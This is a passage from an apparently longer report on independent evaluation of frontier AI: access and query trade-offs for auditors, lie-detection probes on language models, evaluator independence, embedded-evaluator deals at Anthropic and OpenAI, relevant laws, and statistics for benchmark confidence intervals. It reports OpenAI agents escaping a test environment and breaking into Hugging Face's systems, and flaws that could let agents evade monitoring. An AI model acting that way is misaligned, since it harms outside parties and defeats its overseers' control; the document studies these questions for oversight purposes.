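Companies have legitimate reasons to limit access. Internal material can contain trade secrets and personal data. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used even ordinary prompts to extract training text or copy a model's abilities. Evaluators also need to keep their questions secret. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes secure computation that hides the evaluator's prompts from the developer. The computation took just over a minute on a confidential biosecurity benchmark. This method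 protects the questions but does not help an evaluator who needs to read the company's records.

### Trading access for queries and computing power

An evaluator who cannot get more access may be able to get more queries or more computing power. Goyal and colleagues studied when these are good substitutes for access. They trained probes to perform three audit tasks and varied how much of the audited model each probe could access, how many queries it could use, and how many parameters (adjustable numbers) it had, as a proxy for computing power. They ran each combination 64 times, varying the data and the probe's random starting point.

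In the first task, the probe had to estimate a classifier's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups:

$$\Delta = \left|E[f(x)\mid A=1]-E[f(x)\mid A=0]\right|$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the prediction for person *x* and *A* is the person's group. For example, a lender's model that approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other has a gap of 15 percentage points. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, with gaps of many sizes, and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate.

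Larger probes reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, at least for probes with 10,000 or more parameters. Access to the classifier's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

This is to be expected, since the gap depends only on the model's outputs. If an auditor simply compares the approval rates of 50 people in each group, and the true rates are near 50%, the standard error of the gap is about 10 percentage points. With only two people in each group, it is about 50 points, and looking inside the model does little to reduce it.

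The second task was to catch a dishonest developer. When the auditor sent a query, the developer sometimes returned the model's response to a similar input, chosen to produce the opposite answer with similar confidence. The researchers trained 1,500 more small classifiers for this task and scored the probes from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect).

Probes given only the final prediction scored about 0.50, regardless of how many queries or parameters they had. Adding the raw numerical score behind the prediction improved the result by 0.08 on average. The layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. More queries helped up to about 100 per model. These average gains bring the score to only about 0.69, so probes with full access to the internals could detect some cheating but still missed many cases.

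The third task used real language models (Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen) with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model had labelled statements true or false, sometimes under an instruction to deceive. The probe received the user's question and the model's reply, but not that instruction, and had to detect whether the reply was a lie.

Access to the layer nearest the output improved the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Increasing the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 improved the score by about 0.17 without internal access but only 0.06 with it. A probe with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access scored 0.90, nearly matching the 0.92 of a probe with 100 transcripts and one layer. A probe with 3,000 transcripts and one layer scored 0.98. Making the probe 25 times as large added at most 0.035.

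The same probes did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data, such as a model denying that it knew the answer to a harmful question. One layer and a few thousand transcripts may therefore not be enough to detect lies in general. Even with full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one setting, where models under pressure chose a different answer from their usual one, the Llama and Mistral probes did no better than guessing. More access or data sometimes lowered performance, probably because the probe had learned to recognize the effects of the instruction to deceive instead of lying in general.

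In the experiments, the classifiers for the first two tasks took only five numbers as input, so the results may not hold for frontier models. The third task used lies from an existing benchmark, which may be easier to detect than lies in real use. The charts show the best of 64 runs on the test data, so they somewhat overstate what a typical auditor would achieve, although a better method than the researchers' probes might get better results. None of the tasks involved reading internal records or interviewing staff.

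Even so, they give a surveyor a reasonable starting point for negotiations. A surveyor comparing how chatbots treat two groups of customers should ask for a large number of queries. If the developer might be tampering with the answers, more queries of the same kind will not help, and the surveyor should insist on seeing the model's internals or use anonymous accounts.

### Who controls the evaluation

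Access alone does not make an evaluator independent. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish designing an evaluation from controlling the computers, data, money and model access it runs on. An evaluator who depends on a developer's credits may write excellent questions but be unable to run them again after the credits run out.

In the 2025 joint exercise on AI agents by the international network of AI safety institutes, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running any of the models. In a review of 12 African evaluation projects, those that controlled the design but not the infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence.

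A developer can have just as much influence over a well-funded evaluator. It can pick a lenient evaluator if it makes the choice, decline to renew the contract if it pays, leave out awkward questions if it sets them, and remove unfavorable findings if it approves the report. Researchers have tested some of these problems in experiments, but with factories rather than AI developers.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

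In the Indian state of Gujarat, the law required many industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the customer. In 2013 the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published the results of a two-year trial of a different system.

The researchers randomly selected about half of the trial's 473 plants for the new system and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system, auditors no longer depended on the plants for work. Instead, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technical staff then visited a random sample of the plants to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

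Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the legal limit. Repeat measurements showed that auditors had falsely reported a plant as complying in about 29% of readings. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%, to roughly 6%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so it is unlikely that the improvement came simply from hiring better people.

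The plants then reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an honest report to the regulator.

The researchers changed several rules at once, so the trial cannot show how much of the effect came from random assignment, central payment or repeat checks. An AI regulator that adopted only one of these changes might get much less than the full benefit.

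The incentives are similar in AI, and the system does not need hundreds of companies. If a fund assigned four evaluators to four developers at random each year, no developer could reward a lenient evaluator by hiring it again. Four developers would be too few to measure the effect as precisely as in Gujarat, but evaluators would still have less reason to be lenient.

Other parts of the trial are harder to copy. Gujarat's auditors measured smoke against a legal limit, and a second team could repeat the reading. Evaluators often disagree about how to measure deception in a model, and a developer may have changed the model before anyone can repeat the test. The plants had to accept an audit, but most AI developers can refuse one. Few organisations have the skills to examine a frontier model's training, so a fund could not assign just any evaluator to any developer. Repeat checks may be the easiest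 part to copy, because one team can rerun a sample of another's tests if both get the same access.

### Standards for access and independence

In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for a credible outside evaluation. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators need to be able to send prompts they choose and, ideally, to see the model's internals. They also need enough time, enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and control over the evaluation's scope, its methods and how the results are presented. AEF-1 also asks for transparency about methods. A survey could publish a short AEF-1 checklist beside each result, which would at least let readers see limits on the evaluation, such as an evaluator having only three days.

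Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a scale for how much confidence an audit deserves. Miles Brundage, who previously led policy research at OpenAI, now runs AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI auditing. The scale has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

| Level | What the audit can support | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Conclusions mostly about particular systems, relying heavily on what the company says | The best of current practice; recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
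| AAL-2 | Conclusions about the company's risks as a whole, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
| AAL-3 | Conclusions that take still fewer of the company's claims for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Confidence that the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

The levels describe the audit, not how safe the company is. A company could undergo an AAL-2 audit and get a terrible report. AAL-2 would require the auditor to look beyond the model, for example at the company's security and how it makes safety decisions.

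Brundage and colleagues also want evaluators to disclose their financial relationships and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor. The researchers suggest that an official body should check the auditors, much as one already does for accountants who audit American public companies. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Each finding would state the conditions under which it is valid and lapse when they no longer hold, because a model or its safeguards can change within days.

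Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade three parts of an audit's independence from 0 to 3: who controls and pays the auditor, how many components the auditor's AI tools share with the system under audit, and who could have altered the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. An evaluator appointed and paid by a government, with enforceable rights and no shared software, would get 3 for each of the first two parts. But if it relied on logs that the developer could have edited, the evidence would get 1, and so would the whole audit.

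Shared software matters because evaluators increasingly use AI to read large volumes of logs. If the evaluator's AI and the developer's AI come from the same model family, they may miss the same problems. The probability that both miss one is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_A p_B + \rho\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}$$

where the two *p*s are the probabilities that each misses it and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. Suppose each misses 20% of problems. If their misses are unrelated, both miss only 4%. With a correlation of 0.5, they both miss 12%, three times as many. Ghanem and Al-Bander's grades are judgments and not measurements, and taking the lowest grade may be too harsh for some purposes. But they draw attention to a weakness that a rule about money alone would miss.

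### The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Only one outside team investigated what had happened inside OpenAI, and the terms it worked under show that evaluators are far from having the conditions in AEF-1.

The team had three researchers, two from METR and one from another non-profit. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave them two days in its offices and later invited them back twice, for six days in all. (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.) Goyal and colleagues report that the inquiry covered seven questions agreed in advance. The investigators could not query the main model involved in the breach, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

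Three people could not read all the material in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that the agents had much worse judgment than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". More time or staff would probably have helped as much as more access.

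METR and the non-profit Redwood Research also tested a closer arrangement at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and they had to use OpenAI devices that never left the building.

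The two researchers used this access to find several new weaknesses, including some that could have let agents avoid monitoring or security restrictions. OpenAI said it had since fixed all those that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose any redactions. Readers therefore could not tell whether the summary had an important gap. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future.

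### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in such evaluators and said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's Sam Altman promised similar access.

Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting company Accenture, six days later in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test models and safeguards and assess alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends. Embedded evaluators are meant to watch models during training, follow decisions about deployment, talk to employees and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest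 at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, called in an open letter for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports the letter's minimum conditions: frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them, and no payment should depend on what it finds.

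Accenture's role as an evaluator is hard to reconcile with the condition on commercial business. Anthropic (2025) had announced the previous December that the two companies were forming an Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help businesses adopt Claude, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on it. A damaging finding about Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales, which also makes it hard to call Accenture a third-party evaluator.

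Anthropic also pays Accenture directly for its work, although it says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. The letter would allow a direct fee that did not depend on the findings. Evidence from Gujarat suggests that this condition is too weak. Auditors there were lenient because they knew the plant could choose someone else next year, even though nobody formally paid them for a favourable reading.

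METR has fewer financial ties and says it accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives. Anthropic said it was discussing a role for METR, paid for with METR's own money, in some of the embedded work. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Personal ties are hard to avoid in a small field, but evaluators can disclose them, and readers can compare their findings with those of people who have different ties.

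Amodei's promise about editorial control was harder to put into a contract. As recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to sources in The Indian Express's *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies were worried about trade secrets, some of which can be important for judging a model's risk.

Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while those evaluators learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports and would redact only confidential information. It also said evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

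These answers leave a new evaluator at Anthropic with less freedom to publish than an established one. That may be a sensible way to protect secrets, but it also means an evaluator has to earn editorial independence from the company it is evaluating.

### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The newsletter thezvi quotes many of the terms:

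| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it; a team of six for four months | OpenAI selects the staff it can interview and may withhold some material |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed; a second assessment still needs an agreed scope |
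| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests; about six weeks | It may not publish results about models that OpenAI only uses internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings |

Apollo's agreement has the most detailed published terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. This improves on the summer pilot, where evaluators could not disclose that OpenAI had removed something.

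The rules on publishing what employees say are stricter. If an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning, for example, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers would learn that something was missing but probably not what it was.

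Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI responded that evaluators can ask to talk to other employees and that there are no standards yet for this kind of work. It expects to deepen the relationships over time.

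Several critics argue that this falls short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. They include three safety researchers who worked closely with METR on the Hugging Face report and whom OpenAI had recently dismissed. According to thezvi, OpenAI's stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. The researchers say the new terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. They have reason to be critical of the company, but they also know more than most about what an outside evaluator can miss.

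The strongest part of the arrangement may be METR's control over its own work. Within the chosen training run, METR can set its priorities, sample checkpoints and design further experiments as it goes. It will also see records from the monitoring systems. But OpenAI chose the run, so METR will not be able to tell from its results how often the same problems occur elsewhere in the company.

Goodfire's role looks more like a contractor's. It will use its tools to help OpenAI monitor and debug training, which may well make the models safer. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI once considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A survey should not count Goodfire's work as an independent check unless Goodfire can choose the questions and publish the answers.

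OpenAI has also published rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September the company had asked for time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A short delay is sensible when a finding describes a security hole, but the contract should set a fixed deadline. Otherwise, a developer that decides when a problem is fixed can delay publication indefinitely.

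### Choosing between depth and distance

An evaluator who spends months inside a company will see things that other outsiders can't. But they may come to depend on the company for future access, and perhaps for friends and their next job. People who study regulation call the result capture. A captured evaluator may stop asking questions that cause trouble, even without taking a bribe or telling a lie.

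AI has had no trial like the one in Gujarat, so nobody knows how large this effect is for embedded evaluators. But Goyal and colleagues' experiments suggest that many evaluations do not need an embedded team. Surveyors should reserve deep access for questions that require it, such as whether a developer's monitoring system works.

Having embedded and outside evaluators test some of the same systems would also help. Suppose an embedded team reports that a model breaks a rule in 1% of test cases, and an outside team running the same cases finds 6%. The gap does not prove capture, because the embedded team may have tested a newer version or used a different set-up. But it gives everyone a specific disagreement to resolve.

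Contracts matter more for embedded teams because outsiders can check so little of their work. At a minimum, the team should be able to publish its agreement with the developer, a list of the requests the developer refused, and the size and general subject of each redaction. A regulator or another trusted body could read the full report in confidence, and none of these measures would require making trade secrets public.

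A contract can do less to limit the developer's control over which evaluators it invites back the next year. Limiting that control would take a system like Gujarat's, or a legal right of access that did not depend on the company's goodwill.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large frontier developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to report how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model. It does not require an outside audit, so a developer can comply by disclosing that no outside evaluators took part. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", but Goyal and colleagues note that the definition is too narrow to cover the Hugging Face breach.

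The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and test them against attack, but it lets the developers do this themselves. Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice accompanying the Act agree to use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a suitable evaluator.

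Legislators have been more willing to require audits of particular uses. New York City's Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using automated hiring tools that have not had an independent bias audit within the past year. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. Under both laws the company can choose its auditor, as the plants in Gujarat could before the trial.

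The United States has no federal audit requirement for frontier developers. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says its agreements help meet its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but the accord is voluntary. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require audits of frontier companies.

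## Estimating a system's score from a sample of tasks

Even with good access, an evaluator still has to turn right and wrong answers into a score and say how uncertain it is. DualChem, a test Scale AI released in October 2026, has 600 chemistry questions that could serve harmless or harmful ends. The best of roughly 30 models got about 67% right, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. A reader could take the 67% as the model's result on those 600 questions, or as an estimate of how it would do on all questions of that kind. The estimate is less certain, because another 600 questions might have been easier.

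Scale developed DualChem with a centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement agency. In February 2026 the same centre, under an earlier name, co-wrote NIST AI 800-3, a report that distinguishes two ways to read a benchmark score. NIST's *New Report* defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the specific questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy as performance across the broader set of similar questions.

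### Why the same answers give two intervals

A model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, because its output is partly random. This randomness affects estimates of both benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. The choice of tasks adds randomness only to estimates of generalized accuracy, because benchmark accuracy is defined on a fixed set of tasks.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a score into these two parts. For generalized accuracy, with *n* tasks and *K* trials of each, it is

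$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{nK}$$

The between-task variance measures how much the system's chance of success differs from task to task. The within-task variance measures how much its results on the same task differ from trial to trial, averaged over the tasks. For benchmark accuracy, the between-task term is omitted, and the standard error is the square root of what remains.

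Suppose a system scores 70% on 200 tasks, with a between-task variance of 0.15 and a within-task variance of 0.06 (invented figures). The standard errors, in percentage points, are:

| Trials per task | Generalized accuracy | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 2.8 | 0.4 |

With five trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 76% for generalized accuracy and from 68.5% to 71.5% for benchmark accuracy. Each is correct for its own quantity, but an evaluator who reported the narrower one with a claim about "programming ability" would overstate the precision by a factor of nearly four.

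Treating repeated answers to the same task as independent gives the wrong standard error. Running each of 200 tasks five times produces 1,000 answers, and the usual formula for 1,000 independent answers gives a standard error of 1.4 points. This is half the correct figure for generalized accuracy and nearly twice the correct figure for benchmark accuracy.

Whether to use benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy depends on the claim. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, thinks benchmark accuracy is appropriate only when the specific questions matter, as in a driving test whose questions are public or a list of important unsolved problems. He therefore objects that the published intervals for Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work with fewer than 100 tasks, reflect only the variation between runs. A survey of AI capability will nearly always need generalized accuracy.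 Benchmark accuracy is useful for narrower jobs, such as checking whether a developer's published score can be reproduced on the same tasks.

### When to buy tasks and when to buy trials

To estimate generalized accuracy, adding new tasks is better than adding trials on existing tasks if they cost the same. In the example, 1,000 trials spread over 200 tasks give a standard error of 2.8 points, while one trial on each of 1,000 tasks would give 1.4 points. More trials on the original 200 tasks cannot bring the standard error below 2.7 points.

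Good tasks are often expensive, though, because an expert has to write each one and another has to check it. If each task costs *c*<sub>task</sub> to prepare and each trial costs *c*<sub>trial</sub> to run, the cheapest way to reach a given precision is to use about

$$K = \sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{task}}}{c_{\text{trial}}} \times \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}}$$

trials per task. If a task costs $500 and a trial $5 (also invented), this gives about 6. If a task costs no more than a trial, it gives less than 1, so the evaluator should run each task once and spend the rest on more tasks.

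An evaluator who wants benchmark accuracy can only add trials, since adding tasks would change the benchmark. In practice, the same is true for anyone using an existing benchmark that nobody will extend. Miller advises adding no more trials once the within-task variance divided by *K* is small compared with the between-task variance. In the example, five trials reduce the first quantity to 0.012, while the second is 0.15, so a sixth trial would help very little.

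Estimating the two variances separately requires at least two trials per task. One trial per task gives only their sum, here 0.21, which could describe very different systems. One system might fail the same 60 of 200 tasks every time, while another might have a 70% chance of passing each task and fail a different set of about 60 on each run. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that this difference matters in its own right, because a customer can avoid giving the first system the tasks it fails but can do little about the second system's failures. The same researchers ran each task five times in a study of 14 models.

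Miller advises against removing the randomness by setting the model's temperature to zero, and gives the example of a true-or-false test on which the model's chances of being right are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The between-task variance is then 1/12 and the within-task variance 1/6. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. The within-task variance falls to zero, but the between-task variance rises to 1/4. The total is the same as before, and the evaluator can no longer reduce it by running more trials of each question. The score can also change. If the chances were spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the model would score 67% at its normal temperature and 75% at zero.

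### Tasks that come in groups

The formula above assumes that the benchmark's builder drew each task independently. Many draw them in groups, or clusters, such as a dozen questions about one passage of text. A model that misunderstands the passage will probably get several of them wrong, so a dozen such questions carry less information than a dozen about different passages. If the groups are of equal size *m*, and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same group, the standard error grows roughly by

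$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Miller compared ordinary and cluster-adjusted standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the adjusted standard error was about three times as large (1.34 points instead of 0.44), making the benchmark as informative as roughly 1,000 independent questions. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the adjusted error was 1.9 times as large. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.1 times as large, so an evaluator cannot predict the size of the correction just from knowing that questions are grouped.

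The evaluator can also resample the data to see how much the score varies, but has to resample whole groups. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) puts each question to a model in several paraphrases and resamples questions together with all their paraphrases. *evalci* (2026) is a standalone software library for adjustments of this kind. Neither approach works well with very few groups. For example, the 12 projects behind SWE-bench Verified provide weak support for a claim about programming in general.

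### Comparing two systems on the same tasks

Evaluators usually want to know whether one system is better than another, or better than it was last year. If both systems face the same tasks, the evaluator can subtract one result from the other task by task and work out the standard error of those differences. This is a paired comparison. Tasks that are hard for both systems then cancel out:

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

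where *r* is the correlation between the two systems' results across tasks. An unpaired comparison leaves out the last term.

Suppose a second system has the same variances as the one in the earlier example, and the two systems' chances of success have a correlation of 0.8 across the 200 tasks. The standard error of the difference between their scores, in points, is then:

| Comparison | 1 trial per task | 5 trials per task |
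|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Paired | 3.0 | 2.0 |

Pairing requires no extra runs and reduces uncertainty more here than quintupling the number of trials. Extra trials also help more once the comparison is paired, because pairing removes most of the variation between tasks. Randomness in the answers then causes a much larger share of the remaining uncertainty, and extra trials reduce that share.

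Wang found the same pattern in real results from more than 100,000 pairs of models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical unpaired comparison can detect only a gap of about 11 points. Pairing or averaging alone reduces this to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4. In most of the benchmarks, randomness in the answers contributed more to a paired comparison than the choice of tasks did, though this sometimes reversed at low temperatures. All of his data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the pattern may not hold for safety tests.

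A paired comparison needs the result for every task, which developers seldom publish. For readers who have only two overall scores, Wang suggests a rule of thumb that, with one trial per task, the standard error of the difference is usually close to the standard error of a single score. In the example, this rule gives 3.2 points, which is near the true 3.0.

The same quantities tell an evaluator how many tasks to commission. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of *δ* at the usual 5% level, Miller's formula requires

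$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K + \sigma_B^2/K)}{\delta^2}$$

where *ω*² is the variance across tasks of the difference between the systems' chances of success, and the other two variances are their within-task variances. For the two systems above, *ω*² is 0.06. Detecting a 3-point difference would take about 1,570 tasks with one trial each, or about 730 with five. With only 200 tasks and five trials, the smallest difference the evaluator could reliably detect is 5.7 points.

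Failing to find a difference does not show that two systems are equal. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) compared several models with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on questions about 200 papers and found no significant difference for four of them. To claim that one of these four performs as well as Gemini, an evaluator should decide beforehand how small a difference would be unimportant, say 2 points, and then check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies between −2 and +2.

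### Intervals for small sets of tasks

The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate relies on an approximation that fails when there are few tasks or the score is near 0% or 100%. If a system solves 20 tasks out of 20, its estimated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100% and wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. If it solves 18, the interval runs from 77% to 103%.

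The Wilson interval avoids this. For a share *p* of *n* tasks, with *z* = 1.96, it is

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 18 out of 20 this gives 70% to 97%, and for 20 out of 20 it gives 84% to 100%. *n* must be the number of independent tasks, so an evaluator who ran each of the 20 tasks five times still enters 20, not 100. Wang considers the ordinary interval acceptable above about 100 tasks. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) cites work by Bowyer and colleagues which found that the ordinary interval makes results on small benchmarks look much more certain than they are.

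With repeated trials, an evaluator can check an interval by simulation. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the mathematics platform MathArena, does this for models with at least four answers to each question. The researchers estimated the model's chance of success on every question, simulated new results from those chances, and counted how often the interval contained the true average. A 95% interval that contains the true average only 85% of the time is too narrow. MathArena treats its set of questions as fixed, so its check applies to benchmark accuracy. For generalized accuracy, the simulation would also have to draw new questions.

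People who build tests for AI agents sometimes defend using few tasks by arguing that no system can solve a very hard task by luck. Wang agrees in extreme cases, such as a famous open problem, where a single solution would be convincing. But he argues that ordinary statistical standards apply once several systems solve some of the tasks some of the time.

### Generalized linear mixed models

So far the evaluator has only been averaging. NIST AI 800-3 also demonstrates a method that other fields have used for a long time, the generalized linear mixed model (GLMM). It gives every system an ability and every task a difficulty, and predicts the chance of success from the gap between them. A simple version is

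$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_i - d_j, \qquad d_j \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$$

where *p* is the chance that system *i* solves task *j*, *a* is the system's ability and *d* is the task's difficulty. The logarithm keeps every predicted chance between 0 and 1. The model is called "mixed" because it treats the systems as the particular ones under study and the tasks as random draws from a bell-shaped distribution of difficulties. Item response theory is a close relative.

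A system with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of success on a task of average difficulty (0) and a 27% chance on a task with a difficulty of 2. The evaluator calculates the system's generalized accuracy by averaging its chance of success over the whole distribution of difficulties. If that distribution has a standard deviation of 2, the generalized accuracy is about 65%. This is below 73% because hard tasks lower the average more than easy tasks raise it.

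NIST tried the method on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics), BIG-Bench Hard (mostly reasoning puzzles) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the GLMM's estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the plain averages, but its intervals were the narrowest, followed by those from averaging several trials per question and then those from the simplest formula. For benchmark accuracy, the simplest formula's intervals were much too wide. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so whether an evaluator reports a significant difference can depend on which of the two it measures.

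The difficulty estimates showed that chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models, so such labels are not a reliable way for a surveyor to get a balanced mix of easy and hard tasks.

On two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models scored about 83% on average. Their results varied more from question to question in "Penguins in a Table", which consists of word problems about small tables, and more between repeated trials of the same question in "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is valid. An evaluator with a limited budget would therefore spend more of it on new questions for the first task and on repeated trials for the second.

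The narrower intervals depend on assumptions. The simple version above assumes that difficulties follow a bell curve, that answers are independent of one another once ability and difficulty are known, and that each task is equally difficult for every system. The last assumption is doubtful if one system has had unusually good training in chemistry. An evaluator can relax some of these assumptions by adding terms to the statistical model. *Beyond State-of-the-Art*, for example, gives each paper its own random effect to allow for several questions about the same paper. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) does the same for each prompt in an analysis of safety benchmarks, because it gave AI models the same prompts repeatedly under different conditions. NIST points out that a GLMM provides some ways to check its assumptions. If the assumptions fail, the plain average with its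 wider interval is safer.

### Tasks that nobody drew at random

Generalized accuracy treats a benchmark as a random sample from a universe of similar tasks, which Miller describes as hypothetical, infinite and unseen. Most benchmarks are not drawn at random. Their builders choose tasks because a computer can mark them, the data were easy to collect, or current models fail them. The confidence interval accounts for random sampling error but not for the effect of these choices.

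A surveyor can do better by choosing tasks at random from a real list, such as every problem reported last quarter in 300 software projects. "Similar tasks" then means the tasks on that list. The surveyor can also multiply the between-task term by 1 − *n*/*N*, as in a sample of systems, where *n* is now the number of tasks sampled and *N* is the number on the list. When the sample includes the whole list, generalized accuracy becomes benchmark accuracy.

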